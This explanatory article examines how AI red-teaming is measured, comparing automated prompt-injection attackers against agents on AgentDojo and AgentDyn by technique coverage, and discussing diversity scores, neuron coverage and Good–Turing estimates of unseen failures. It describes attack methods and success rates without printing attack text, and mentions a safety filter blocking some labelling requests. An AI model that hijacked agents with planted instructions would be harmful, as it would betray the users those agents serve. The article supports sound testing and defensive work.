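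In one office-work domain, adding the Spotlighting defence raised the attack success rate from 35.4% to 47.7%. He and colleagues suggest that the defence may have made the planted text easier for the model to interpret, or that clear refusals helped ASPIRE abandon poor attacks sooner. If the second explanation is right, the higher rate partly reflects a change in which attacks ASPIRE tried. Replaying the same attacks with and without the defence would help distinguish between the two explanations.

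The count of 96 also has no natural denominator. The successful tests involved 43 consequences, 6 methods and 40 places, which can be combined in 10,320 ways, but most of those combinations would be meaningless, such as a bank payment made through a calendar. Elsewhere, He and colleagues report reaching all 27 places where an attacker could plant text, so they probably subdivided some of those places to get 40.

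Tools are easier to count because the agent's software lists them. ASPIRE's attacks reached 60 of the 61 tools the agents use to read outside material, which He and colleagues describe as near-complete coverage. The attacks reached only 52 of the 90 tools the agents use to take actions (25 of 27 on AgentDojo and 27 of 63 on AgentDyn). Coverage of these action tools matters more for estimating harm because an attack usually does damage through an action.

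### All 34 techniques worked on one model

For each scenario, AutoPI tries an attack based on each sub-technique, then revises the attacks that fail. The researchers ran it on AgentDojo against Qwen3.6-35B, an open model, and compared it with three recent automated attackers. The success rates below are the shares of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded.

| Attacker | Scenarios broken | Techniques that worked, of 34 | Sub-techniques that worked, of 132 |
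|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, working through the list | 42.9% | 31 | 78 |
| AutoPI, revising one starting attack | 68.2% | 20 | 35 |
| Climbing the Hill | 84.1% | 21 | 38 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 | 48 |
| AutoDojo, on three of the four groups of tasks | 62.2% | 21 | 38 |

AutoPI covered 91% of the techniques when it worked through the list, and no rival exceeded 65%. These figures come from long runs in which the rivals had more than an equal share of computing, so a shortage of computing doesn't explain their lower scores. There was also a trade-off within AutoPI between breaking more scenarios and making more techniques work. With 529 attempts per scenario, it broke 67.0% of scenarios by revising one starting attack. Working through the list broke 42.9% but made 11 more techniques work.

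The three rivals together covered 28 techniques, including the three that never worked for AutoPI, so the four tools together got all 34 techniques to work against Qwen. AutoPI missed those three because of limits in its search, and a developer would have been wrong to conclude that Qwen could resist them.

AutoPI's lead also depends on how many successes each tool contributes. With samples of 98 successes each, AutoPI covered 22.9 techniques on average, compared with 20.4 for PIMiner and 16.5 for Climbing the Hill. AutoPI came last on the 41 scenarios from Gray Swan's later competition. With eight successes each, PIMiner covered 16.9 techniques, Climbing the Hill 13.5 and AutoPI 8.8. PIMiner's attacks there combined about five techniques on average, all of which counted toward its total, while AutoPI's combined fewer than two.

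Against Claude Haiku 5.5, a more resistant model, AutoPI covered nine techniques and its best rival covered seven. *AutoPI* reports 20% to 50% higher success and 25% to 400% higher class coverage against this model, but these percentages come from very small counts. AutoPI broke 6 of 97 scenarios, its rivals broke 4 or 5, and a single fixed attack supplied with AgentDojo broke 4. The 400% increase in class coverage was from one class to five.

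The drop from 31 techniques on Qwen to 9 on Haiku also exaggerates the difference between the models. AutoPI attacked 946 scenarios on Qwen, almost ten times as many as on Haiku, and the researchers used a stricter labelling rule for Haiku. Haiku did resist far more attacks, but a fair comparison of coverage would use the same scenarios and labelling rule for both models.

### Why trained attackers repeat themselves

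Suppose one attack approach works 30% of the time and another works 20% of the time. If training rewards every success equally, the attacker gets the most reward by always using the first approach, so the second gradually disappears, even though the developer still has both weaknesses to fix. The same pressure probably explains why the question-writing model trained by Perez and colleagues kept using the word "invisible".

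OpenAI saw this narrowing while developing GPT-Red. In preliminary experiments, an attacker that Wallace and colleagues trained against a single defending model often settled on a narrow class of strategies. Attackers were also more likely to narrow their strategies when only the attacker was learning, and they did worse against models they had not trained against. These early results don't establish that the final GPT-Red had the same fault.

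OpenAI's remedy was to train the attacker against many defenders with different strengths, so that a single strategy would no longer earn the most reward. In one test, Wallace and colleagues trained an early attacker against nine fixed models, then tried the attacks it found for each model on the other eight. Many did not transfer, which suggests the attacker had adapted to each model's weaknesses. But an attack can also fail to transfer because of its wording, so the test doesn't measure how many techniques the attacker used. The remedy also depends on the defenders having different weaknesses, but one style of attack found by GPT-Red worked reliably on a wide range of models.

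Wallace and colleagues judged the final GPT-Red's diversity by "qualitative inspection" and found it strong. A count against a published list of attack techniques would let others check that judgement and compare GPT-Red with its successors.

*AutoPI* reports that Google DeepMind now rewards its red-teaming system for finding fundamentally different manipulation techniques, but not for rewording old ones. Google publishes neither its list of strategies nor a coverage figure. Changing the reward addresses the problem more directly than adding defenders, but it requires a judge that can tell a new technique from a disguised old one, because the attacker will learn to produce whatever the judge mistakes for new.

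Language models tend to repeat themselves even without such training. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *AutoRedClaw* that an unguided model generating attacks on personal-assistant agents kept returning to a few familiar pairings of risk and strategy. They therefore keep a running count of the test cases collected for each pairing and tell the model to favour pairings with few cases.

Training a defence on repetitive attacks can also weaken it. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reported that training on more attacks had left agents easier to hijack. *AutoPI* cites an experiment in which the success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7% after researchers added automatically generated attacks, clustered around two templates, to a model's training. The model had apparently learned to recognise the templates but not to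 ignore planted instructions in general.

Training on more techniques should reduce this problem, and *AutoPI* cites work on jailbreaks in which broader training helped against unfamiliar attacks even when the number of examples stayed the same. The AutoPI researchers have not trained a defence on their own attacks, so they have not shown that the attacks' wider coverage makes a model more robust.

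### Techniques tried and techniques that worked

A low coverage score can mean that the system is strong or that the tester tried few techniques. Suppose one team tries all 34 techniques and gets 6 to work, while another tries only 6 and all of them work. Both teams report 18% coverage. The first team's system resisted 28 techniques, at least for as long as the team tried them, but nobody knows how the second team's system would respond to the 28 that its team didn't try. Reporting how many techniques each team tried would show this difference. Teams should also report how many times they tried each technique, because a single failed attempt is weak evidence that a technique doesn't work.

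The number of planned attempts can also overstate how much testing was done. On the competition scenarios, the model that writes AutoPI's attacks declined some goals and produced nothing usable in 24% of planned attempts, so an unbroken scenario received an average of 378 attempts instead of 529. AutoPI also stops working on a scenario after its first success, so techniques late in the list get fewer chances, and some may have failed to appear only for that reason.

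The number of cells grows quickly when testers count attempts in more detail. Li and colleagues' 9 risks and 12 strategies make 108 pairings, and including 2 stages of attack and 5 places where an agent stores lasting information raises the total to 1,080 combinations. Their finished benchmark has 330 cases, which include every risk, strategy and storage place but can cover at most 31% of the combinations.

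Technique coverage counts a technique that works once the same as one that works hundreds of times. Climbing the Hill had 788 labelled successes on AgentDojo, and one of them raised its class coverage from five out of six to six out of six. The score also stays the same if a defence cuts a technique's success rate from 50% to 1%. Reporting how many techniques work in at least 1% and at least 10% of scenarios would reveal such an improvement without new tests.

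The count also depends on labels that may be wrong. In *AutoPI*, Claude Opus 5.5 labelled each successful attack three times without being told which tool had produced it, and on Qwen a technique counted if at least two of the three labels agreed. When checked against one researcher's judgements, a single labelling was wrong on about 11% of the sub-techniques it reported and missed about 13% of those present. Claude's safety filter also blocked some labelling requests, which excluded 10% of PIMiner's successes on Qwen and 5% of Climbing the Hill's, and may have slightly lowered these rivals' scores.

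False labels add up over many successful attacks, and one is enough to fill an empty cell. If a labeller wrongly reports a particular technique in 1% of attacks, the chance of at least one false entry over 400 attacks is about 98%. Labelling each attack three times and counting the technique only if at least two labels report it would cut that chance to 11% if the errors were independent. The errors probably aren't independent, because the same model labels the text each time with the same instructions. A person should therefore read the successful attacks behind any technique that appears only once or twice.

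Testing techniques one at a time can also miss combinations that work. PIAtlas found that a typical collected attack combines three techniques from two classes, but AutoPI requests only one sub-technique at a time. The 132 sub-techniques form 8,646 pairs and 374,660 groups of three, so a system could resist every sub-technique alone and still fail against an untested combination. When a combined attack works, every technique in it counts as successful, even if only one mattered. The fixed attack supplied with AgentDojo, for example, scores 5 out of 34 with a single template.

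No list can include techniques that nobody has thought of. AutoPI also leaves out some known kinds of attack, including strings that a program optimises without trying to keep them readable, and attacks hidden in images or sound. If researchers added six techniques to the list, AutoPI's 31 successes would cover 78% of it instead of 91%, even with the same model and attacks. Testers therefore need to state which version of the list they used for each score. They could also publish the share of successful attacks that fit none of its entries, since a rising share would suggest that the list is out of date.

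### Diversity scores that need no list

A tester can instead measure how different the successful attacks are from each other. An encoder model converts each text into a list of numbers called an embedding, so that texts it treats as similar get similar numbers. The average distance between embeddings is one measure of diversity. Another is the Vendi score, which uses the same embeddings to estimate the effective number of different texts. For 100 texts, it ranges from 1 if they are all identical to 100 if they have nothing in common.

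Such diversity scores can register an attack that isn't on any list, which technique coverage can't do. But they can also rise when the wording changes but the technique doesn't. *AutoPI* cites an earlier study in which trained attackers raised their scores by changing capitalization and adding irrelevant opening words. Those edits wouldn't increase technique coverage if the labels were right.

The Vendi score also depends on the encoder. For equal samples of successful attacks on AgentDojo, AutoPI and PIMiner both scored 9.7 with one encoder, but with another, PIMiner scored 13.9 and AutoPI no more than 11.8. The researchers had replaced each attacker's goal with a placeholder so that different goals would not count as variety. On the scenarios that the fixed attack had not broken, AutoPI scored higher with both encoders.

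He and colleagues use a different kind of score, which measures how evenly successes are spread over categories. If *p*<sub>k</sub> is the share of successes in category *k* and there are *K* categories, normalised entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p*<sub>k</sub> ln *p*<sub>k</sub> / ln *K*

Normalized entropy is 1 when every category has the same share of the vulnerabilities and 0 when one category has them all. Suppose an attacker finds 100 vulnerabilities in four categories. If each category has 25, the entropy is 1. If one has 97 and the others have one each, it is about 0.12. Coverage of the four categories is 100% in both cases.

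In He and colleagues' experiments, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had an attack success rate of 42.3% on AgentDyn, compared with 37.8% for the larger Gemini 3.7 Flash. But its successes clustered on fewer kinds of harm, so its entropy for harmful consequences was 0.593, compared with 0.903 for the larger model. A developer who chose between them by AgentDyn success rate would have picked the attacker that produced a narrower range of harms.

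## Neuron coverage as a measure of testing

Technique coverage needs a list that somebody has to write, whereas a neural network already has a countable set of parts, its neurons. Each neuron, or unit, produces a number, its activation, for every input. Neuron coverage is the share of these units that at least one test input activates above a chosen threshold *t*:

neuron coverage = (units with activation above *t* for at least one input) / (all units)

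Suppose a chatbot ran on a network with only six units, A to F, and two requests produced these activations:

| Request | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Where is my refund?" | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| "Write a poem in French" | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

With a threshold of 0.5, ten rewordings of the refund question that all produce roughly the first row activate only A and B, so they score 2/6, or 33%. One refund question and one request for a poem together activate five of the six units and score 83%. Two different inputs therefore score higher than ten similar ones, as they should on any sensible measure of coverage.

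Neuron coverage also depends on the threshold. At 0.75, the ten similar inputs cover 17% of the neurons and the two different ones cover 50%. At 0.25, the ten similar inputs cover 50% and the two different ones, both harmless requests, cover 100%.

### From DeepXplore to the first doubts

Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage in 2017 as a counterpart to code coverage. Their tool, DeepXplore, altered images and other inputs both to activate unused units and to make several networks trained for the same task disagree. A disagreement suggests that at least one network is wrong, so nobody has to label the inputs by hand. DeepXplore found thousands of errors. In one, slightly darkening a road scene made a self-driving system steer into a guardrail.

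To explain why coverage matters, Pei and colleagues imagine a network that misclassifies a face as a car when its "nose" and "red" units both respond strongly, as they might to a photo of a clown. Ordinary test photos would probably miss this error. But tests that achieve full neuron coverage could miss it too, because a photo of a face and a photo of a red car would together activate both units. Two inputs can be enough to activate each of twenty units once, but if each unit is either on or off, there are more than a million possible combinations.

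DeepXplore's success was also weak evidence for the coverage measure, because the tool searched directly for errors. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that earlier studies probably found faults because of this kind of search, not because of high coverage. Inputs altered to cause errors exist throughout the space that coverage criteria divide into cells, so a search for errors can find them almost anywhere.

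In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested what happens when testers deliberately raise neuron coverage. They modified two standard attack methods to activate more neurons and generated 2,095 test suites for eight image networks. Of 64 results, only two showed a strong positive correlation between neuron coverage and the attacks' success, while 33 showed a negative one. Higher coverage also tended to come with less natural images.

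An attack that must activate new units as well as cause an error has two goals that can conflict, so it is unsurprising that it succeeds somewhat less often. The results are good evidence against using neuron coverage as a target, but weaker evidence about suites that testers built for other reasons and only measured afterwards. Harel-Canada and colleagues do not call the measure useless.

### Holding the number of tests constant

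Researchers had already found a similar problem with code coverage. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, drew 31,000 random test suites from the existing tests of five large Java programs. They introduced thousands of small faults into each program, such as a reversed condition, and counted how many each suite detected.

When Inozemtseva and Holmes ignored the number of tests in a suite, code coverage appeared to predict fault detection very well. The rank correlation between coverage and the share of faults detected was between 0.79 and 0.95, where 1 would mean that a suite with higher coverage always detected more. But a suite of 1,000 tests will usually both run more code and detect more faults than a suite of ten, simply because it is larger. When they compared only suites of the same size, the correlation fell to roughly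 zero for Joda Time, a library for handling dates. For Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, so coverage still helped predict fault detection. They concluded that low coverage can reveal a poorly tested part of a program, but high coverage does not show that a suite is effective.

Comparisons of large AI test campaigns need the same control. Suppose campaign A sends 50,000 probes, reaches 60% coverage and finds 40 kinds of failure, while campaign B sends 5,000, reaches 40% and finds 22. An analyst can repeatedly draw 5,000 of A's probes at random and count the kinds of failure they found. If the average is 15, B's probes were better chosen, and A found more kinds of failure only because it sent ten times as many probes.

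Holmes later joined Chen, Gopinath and colleagues in criticising how the 2014 study controlled for size (*Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, 2020). They point out that developers don't pick tests at random until they reach a fixed number. Developers often add a test because something is still untested, so the extra tests are how they gain coverage. Holding size constant therefore removes part of the effect the researcher wants to measure.

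Fixing suite size can also make a useful measure look useless. For one real fault, Chen and colleagues had 6,068 tests, 23 of which could detect it. A suite made of a random tenth of them would include at least one of the 23 about 91% of the time. With so few misses to predict, even a perfect measure could correlate with detection at no more than about 0.56. This ceiling applies to a single fault that a suite either detects or misses. Inozemtseva and Holmes measured the share of many faults detected, so the ceiling doesn't directly explain their result for Joda Time.

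Chen and colleagues would compare tests chosen for coverage with the same number chosen at random. This is a fairer test of coverage because it applies the measure as a developer would, and it still prevents a suite from doing better only because it is larger.

### Neuron coverage in language models

Most early work on neuron coverage used image networks. Ren and colleagues instead studied six language models: BERT, ALBERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2, LLaMA and T5. All are transformers, the design behind current chatbots, but they are old and small, with 12 million to 7 billion parameters (learned numbers). Four of the six tasks were classification: sorting news by topic, judging the sentiment of reviews, and deciding whether two questions mean the same thing or whether one sentence follows from another. The other two were translation and summarisation.

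Ren and colleagues compared seven criteria, including plain neuron coverage (NC), on three models, with three settings each for NC and KMNC. The table shows how often each criterion ranked test suites in the expected order of variety and of balance between categories. A unit's usual range is the range of its activations on the training data.

| Criterion | What it measures | Variety | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
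| NC | Units activated above a threshold | 6 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| KMNC | Sections of each unit's usual range that the tests reach | 8 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| NBC | Units pushed above or below their usual range | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| SNAC | Units pushed above their usual range | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| NLC and NLC+ | How units in the same layer vary together | 3 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| CC | Causal links between units that the tests reveal | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

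**Revealing errors.** The researchers began with 5,000 inputs that the model handled correctly, then added 5,000 slightly altered versions that either all caused errors or all did not. Adding the inputs that caused errors raised coverage by only about 0.3 percentage points more, on average, than adding the others (the paper prints both 0.28 and 0.32). For models like BERT, NBC rose by 19.8 points with the errors and 19.3 points without them. A tester who had added only the inputs that caused errors might have credited the errors with the 20-point rise, though almost any 5,000 new inputs would have produced it. Many of the differences were statistically significant, but they were too small to help a tester recognise a suite that reveals errors.

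The criteria did much better at measuring variety. Ren and colleagues compared three test suites: 5,000 varied texts, 5,000 texts made up of a few originals and many slight alterations of them, and a larger suite made in the same way as the second. They expected the varied suite to score highest and the smaller altered suite lowest. The criteria produced this order in 26 of 33 classification cases and 18 of 22 translation and summarisation cases. With a threshold of 0.75, for example, NC on BERT was 83% for the varied suite, 75% for the larger altered suite and 66% for the smaller one. Adding more alterations raised the score, but not to the level of a smaller, more varied suite.

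In this study, a sample's fairness means its balance between the categories in a classification task, not fair treatment of people. The researchers expected 5,000 texts split evenly between two categories to score highest, followed by 5,000 texts from one category, then 2,500 texts from one category. This order held in 30 of 33 cases.

Ren and colleagues tested whether neuron coverage could guide test generation. Their software made small random changes to 1,000 starting texts, such as replacing a word with a synonym, until it had produced 10,000 new ones. Without guidance, 1,589 of the new texts caused errors. When the software kept and further altered texts that raised NC, 1,604 did, a difference that could easily be chance. Using NC, NBC and SNAC together gave 2,045, 29% more than random changes. The combined method took about 265 extra seconds on classification tasks and more than two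 hours on translation and summarisation. Ren and colleagues do not report how many errors the random method would have found in that extra time, so it is unclear whether the guidance was worth the extra time.

The results on variety and balance also depend on the researchers' assumption about which suite should score higher. They took the test of variety from the paper that introduced NLC. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, question that paper's assumed ranking of test suites. They also object that NLC can fall when testers add inputs and can change with the order of the inputs, which should not happen with a coverage measure. Ren and colleagues found that adding inputs often lowered NLC, and that the score on NLC+, a variant meant to prevent this, depended on the order of the inputs.

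### Covering the requirements instead of the network

For programs written by language models, Tambon and colleagues use prompt coverage, the share of the requirements in the developer's request that the tests cover. In one example, the requested function averages the whole numbers from *n* to *m*, rounds the result and converts it to binary, and returns −1 if *n* is greater than *m*. Two ordinary tests cover the averaging and the rounding, which are two of the three requirements, so a third test is needed to cover the −1 rule.

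To match tests to requirements automatically, Tambon and colleagues ask a language model whether a test is consistent with the request, and measure the probability it assigns to "yes". They then adjust the model's internal calculations to give one requirement more weight. If this raises the probability enough, the test counts as covering that requirement. The match is an estimate, because it depends on a threshold the researchers tuned on examples.

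They also controlled for suite size. For suites of three tests on HumanEval+, a set of short programming problems, they used a statistical model to estimate that going from no prompt coverage to full coverage raised the chance of detecting a fault by 39 or 15 percentage points, depending on which language model was used to measure coverage. On LiveCodeBench, a harder set, the gain was 7 or 9 points. The gain shrank as the number of tests per suite increased.

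The headline claim that prompt coverage finds over 30% more faults than code coverage refers to a difference in percentage points. In relative terms, it found about 2.5 times as many. Code coverage still found four faults on HumanEval+ and five on LiveCodeBench that prompt coverage missed, which is a good reason to use both.

Part of the advantage of prompt coverage came from better expected answers. On HumanEval+, the tests written for code coverage made 54 of the 88 faulty programs behave wrongly but flagged only 16 of them. The language model that wrote those tests was given the faulty code and may have treated its output as correct. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues, 2026) found a larger gap between triggering and detecting faults, using 6,066 faults chosen because most tests missed them. Suites that maximised one of three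 standard criteria triggered 32% to 39% of the faults on average but detected only about 1% to 2%, mainly because the tests' expected answers were wrong. An AI test campaign can fail in the same way if a probe draws out a harmful answer and the judge passes it.

### What a red team could use it for

Neuron coverage could help a red team notice that its tests have become repetitive. If 10,000 new jailbreak attempts activate almost no new units, they may be rewordings of earlier ones, and the team could switch to another language or part of the product. The measure doesn't depend on a list of attack techniques, so it might also flag an unusual input that fits no category. But it requires access to the model's activations, which outside testers of a closed model rarely have.

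A high score doesn't show that the team examined harmful behaviour, because harmless text may activate most of the units. In the study by Ren and colleagues, the 5,000 inputs that BERT handled correctly already activated 100% of its units at a threshold of 0.25, so adding thousands of inputs that it handled incorrectly could not raise the score. A chatbot's developer might likewise get close to 100% with questions about cooking, tax and football, and learn nothing about how the chatbot responds to someone planning a poisoning.

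Raising the threshold leaves more room for the score to improve but doesn't tie it to harm. Ren and colleagues also averaged each unit's activation over the whole text, which might hide some dangerous inputs. A unit that responds strongly to one planted sentence in a long email might never cross the threshold. They leave prompt injection to future work.

A developer with access to the activations could test whether neuron coverage helps find failures. From 50,000 candidate probes, the developer would choose 1,000 at random, 1,000 that together activate the most units, and 1,000 whose wording differs most according to an embedding score, which requires no access to the model under test. People would then review all the responses without knowing how the probes were chosen, and count the distinct failures in each group. Unless the second group had clearly more failures than each of the others,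 the developer would have little reason to compute neuron coverage.

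## Estimating the failures that tests have not found

Suppose a developer draws 10,000 conversations at random from a chatbot's real use, reviews them all and finds no failures. A failure rate of 3 in 10,000 would still give this result about one time in 20, so the developer can't rule it out at the usual 95% level. At 10 million conversations a day, that rate would mean 3,000 failures a day.

### Where the 3 in 10,000 comes from

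If every conversation independently fails with probability *p*, the chance that *n* conversations all succeed is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Doctors have used the same rule for decades. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) advised surgeons to remember it when reading about an operation with no reported complications in more than 30 patients.

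The bound is the highest failure rate that remains plausible, so it is usually well above a best guess. Laplace's rule of succession gives one such guess, 1/(*n* + 2), which comes to about 1,000 failures a day in this example. The rule assumes that every failure rate was equally plausible before the test, which is hard to defend for a system that its developer has trained to avoid failures.

Most public test sets are too small to give much reassurance. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that finding no failures in 520 prompts puts an upper bound of 0.57% on the failure rate. With 2,100 prompts, the largest set it reviews, the bound is 0.14%. If a model's true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, a set of 313 prompts will produce no failures 73.1% of the time.

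The formula also requires independent tests. If the 10,000 tests are 100 prompts repeated 100 times, they may give little more information than 100 tests, which would put the bound near 3%. Published results often count something other than independent tests. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines an OpenAI result based on repeated runs of a single task and an Anthropic result that counts tasks, each tried 30 times. Neither count can go straight into the formula. A reported 0% with no denominator may not mean zero failures, since 2 in 1,000 also rounds to 0%.

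If the judge catches only half of all real failures, the bound doubles to 6 in 10,000. The forecast can also change with the definition of failure, so *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates it under three definitions, multiplying the failure rate by the number of queries each time. The narrowest counts only harmful answers, the next adds other answers that aren't refusals, and the broadest adds gibberish.

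The bound does not hold for hand-picked tests, because the tester chooses the mix of requests. Ten thousand clean answers about refunds are not evidence of how the system handles questions about drug doses. If the tester deliberately picked hard cases, the failure rate in ordinary use may well be below 3 in 10,000, but the formula can't show how far below. Users may also send ordinary requests that the tester never considered.

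In adaptive tests, each attempt depends on earlier answers, so there is no fixed *p* to bound. An attacker who has failed 10,000 times may still find, with one more revision, an approach that works every time.

### Counting the kinds that appear once

The failures found in a sample of tests provide information about the kinds of failure it missed. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies methods from ecology to this problem. An ecologist who collects insects in a rain forest will miss many rare species, but can use the number of species that turned up only once or twice to estimate how much the sample missed. In *STADS*, each test input corresponds to an insect, and the behaviour it triggers corresponds to the insect's species.

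The main tool is the Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing developed while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War:

chance that the next item is of a new kind ≈ *f*<sub>1</sub> / *n*

Here *f*<sub>1</sub> is the number of kinds that appear exactly once in a sample of *n* items. The estimate works because an item removed at random from the sample stands in for the next one the tester will draw. The rest of the sample lacks the removed item's kind only if that kind appeared once, which happens with probability *f*<sub>1</sub>/*n*.

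Suppose a developer takes a random sample of 300 failures from real use, and reviewers sort them into 40 kinds, 12 of which appear only once. The chance that the next failure is of a new kind is about 12/300, or 4%. That 4% is a share of failures, not conversations. If one conversation in 1,000 fails, 10 million conversations a day include 10,000 failures, and about 400 of them are of kinds the developer has never seen.

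A related formula, *f*<sub>1</sub>²/(2*f*<sub>2</sub>), gives a lower bound on the number of unseen kinds, where *f*<sub>2</sub> is the number of kinds that appear exactly twice. If 8 of the 40 kinds appear twice, the lower bound is about 9. The true number could be much larger, because even if there were hundreds of extremely rare kinds, a sample of 300 would contain almost none of them.

The 4% estimate is also imprecise. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives an error bound for the Good–Turing estimate that holds for any mix of failure kinds. For 300 items at 95% confidence, the bound is about 30 percentage points in either direction, which is too wide to be useful here. A standard large-sample approximation gives a much narrower range, roughly 0.6% to 7.4% if 8 kinds appear twice. A developer could reasonably say that a few per cent of failures are of unseen kinds, but not that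 the figure has fallen from 4% to 3%.

Near-copies can lower the estimate even though they reveal nothing new about the system. If an engineer adds 270 slightly altered versions of failures whose kinds already appear several times, 12 kinds still appear only once, but the sample now has 570 items, so the estimate drops to about 2%. If the engineer had also copied the failures of those 12 kinds, no kind would appear only once and the estimate would have dropped to zero.

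Automated red teaming produces many near-copies, so developers should apply the formula to failures sampled from use or from a test generator that doesn't change. A running total of successful attacks, such as the straight lines plotted from Gray Swan's competition, can't be used for the estimate because it doesn't record the kinds of failure.

Böhme tested the idea on a fuzzer, a program that feeds huge numbers of semi-random inputs to other software. The fuzzer, AFL, ran for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a widely used image library, and Böhme counted each path through the library's code as a species.

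| Time | Inputs | Paths seen once | Chance that the next input takes a new path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 63.6 million | 447 | about 7 in a million |
| 24 hours | 124.8 million | 95 | about 0.8 in a million |

AFL found no crashes, so any crash would be a new kind of behaviour. Böhme therefore uses the chance of finding a new kind as an upper limit on the chance that the next input reveals a crash. For independent tests, the older rule gives a tighter limit: after 24 hours, 3/*n* is about 0.02 in a million, about a thirtieth of Böhme's limit. The Good–Turing estimate is more useful for deciding when to stop, because it shows whether the search is still finding new behaviour.

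### Who decides what counts as one kind

Böhme's software identified each path automatically. No comparable tool exists for a chatbot's failures, so reviewers or another model have to group them, and the estimate can be almost any number depending on how they do it. If reviewers sort the 300 failures into five broad harms, probably no harm will appear only once and the estimate will be zero. If they treat every wording as a separate kind of failure, all 300 will appear once and the estimate will be 100%.

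A practical rule is to group two failures if the same repair would fix both. The 4% then means that about one failure in 25 needs a repair that nobody has started. But engineers may not know what a repair will fix until they try it, and retraining a model can fix several unrelated faults. Reviewers should therefore set the grouping rules before they count, and publish the estimate for at least two levels of detail.

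Even experts misclassify things. Böhme cites a study in which experts judging whether two pictures showed the same species of bumblebee were right only 60% of the time. If reviewers wrongly give three failures of common kinds a new label each, the number of kinds seen once rises from 12 to 15 and the estimate from 4% to 5%. A second reviewer can catch this by checking only the rare kinds. The opposite mistake, filing a new kind of failure under a familiar label, is harder to find because the failure is mixed in with many others.

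Böhme's framework also requires the same input to produce the same behaviour every time. A language model doesn't meet this condition, so reviewers have to classify each request and its answer as one item.

A single test can also reveal several kinds of failure. In one run, an agent might leak a file, delete the record of the leak and give the user a false report. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) shows how badly this can distort the estimate. In its invented program, the hundredth test enters an unexplored part of the code and raises the number of code elements seen exactly once from 4 to 1,021. The Good–Turing estimate jumps to 10.21, although a probability cannot exceed 1.

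Lee and Böhme instead count the tests that contain at least one element seen in no other test. There are 3 such tests in 100, so the estimate is 3%. On eight real programs, this method's median error was a fifth of the usual method's. For the agent, a developer would count a run with three such elements once.

### What adaptive search does to the estimate

The Good–Turing estimate assumes that the chance of drawing each kind stays the same throughout the campaign. AFL breaks this assumption because it keeps inputs that reached new paths and alters them further, which makes neighbouring paths easier to reach. In Böhme's run, the number of paths seemed to be levelling off at about 3,000 shortly before the six-hour mark. Then AFL suddenly found many more and ended the week with 5,392.

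Böhme expected this bias to fade as discoveries slowed, and the early experiments were encouraging. But a later paper, *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021), found that the standard estimators substantially understate the remaining risk of an adaptive campaign. An engineer who stops when the estimate reaches an acceptable level might need a campaign orders of magnitude longer to reach that level of risk.

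The same thing can happen when a trained attacker tests an AI system. If it keeps using a few successful strategies, it will produce many repeats and few kinds of failure that appear only once, so the estimate will be low even if most of the failure space is unexplored. OpenAI's trained attacker for Atlas found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human red teaming campaign, and no calculation based only on the human results could have reliably predicted them.

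A search that avoids repetition has the opposite effect. If every test is designed to trigger something new, each kind appears only once and the estimate stays at 100% until the tests stop finding new kinds. Böhme therefore excludes tools that systematically visit each path once. The formula is also unsuitable for a campaign that runs one probe in each cell of a grid.

One solution is to reserve part of the testing budget, perhaps a tenth, for random sampling by a fixed method, and to calculate the estimate from those samples alone. The adaptive search can use the rest to find as many failures as possible.

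Random sampling still can't reveal failures that the test generator can't trigger. Ecologists have the same problem with light traps, which miss insects that aren't attracted to light. If a generator writes only in English, an estimate that 4% of its failures are of unseen kinds provides no information about failures in Swahili.

### Situations with too few tests

A situation that testers have seen once is hardly better understood than one they have never seen. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, therefore propose measuring the share of use that falls in situations with fewer than *τ* samples:

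*B*(*τ*) = sum of *P*(*x*) over all situations *x* with fewer than *τ* samples

*P*(*x*) is the share of real use that occurs in situation *x*. With *τ* = 1, the blind-spot mass is the share of use in unseen situations, which the Good–Turing method estimates.

Pal and colleagues applied the measure to data from wearable motion sensors. Each situation combined an activity, such as walking, with features such as the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement. About 95% of use fell in situations with fewer than five samples. They found about the same figure for 275 hospital admissions grouped by main diagnosis, and they present this as evidence that the method is general.

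The agreement is weak evidence because the result depends on how finely the researchers divide the situations. In one sensor dataset, adding tilt and intensity raised the number of situations from 14 to 78, and the 95% figure comes from an even finer division. Almost any dataset will reach 100% if they divide it finely enough.

The published figures also set *P*(*x*) to each situation's share of the sample, which gives unseen situations no weight. With *τ* = 1, that calculation would always return zero, so the experiments don't test the Good–Turing part of the method. They don't involve language models either.

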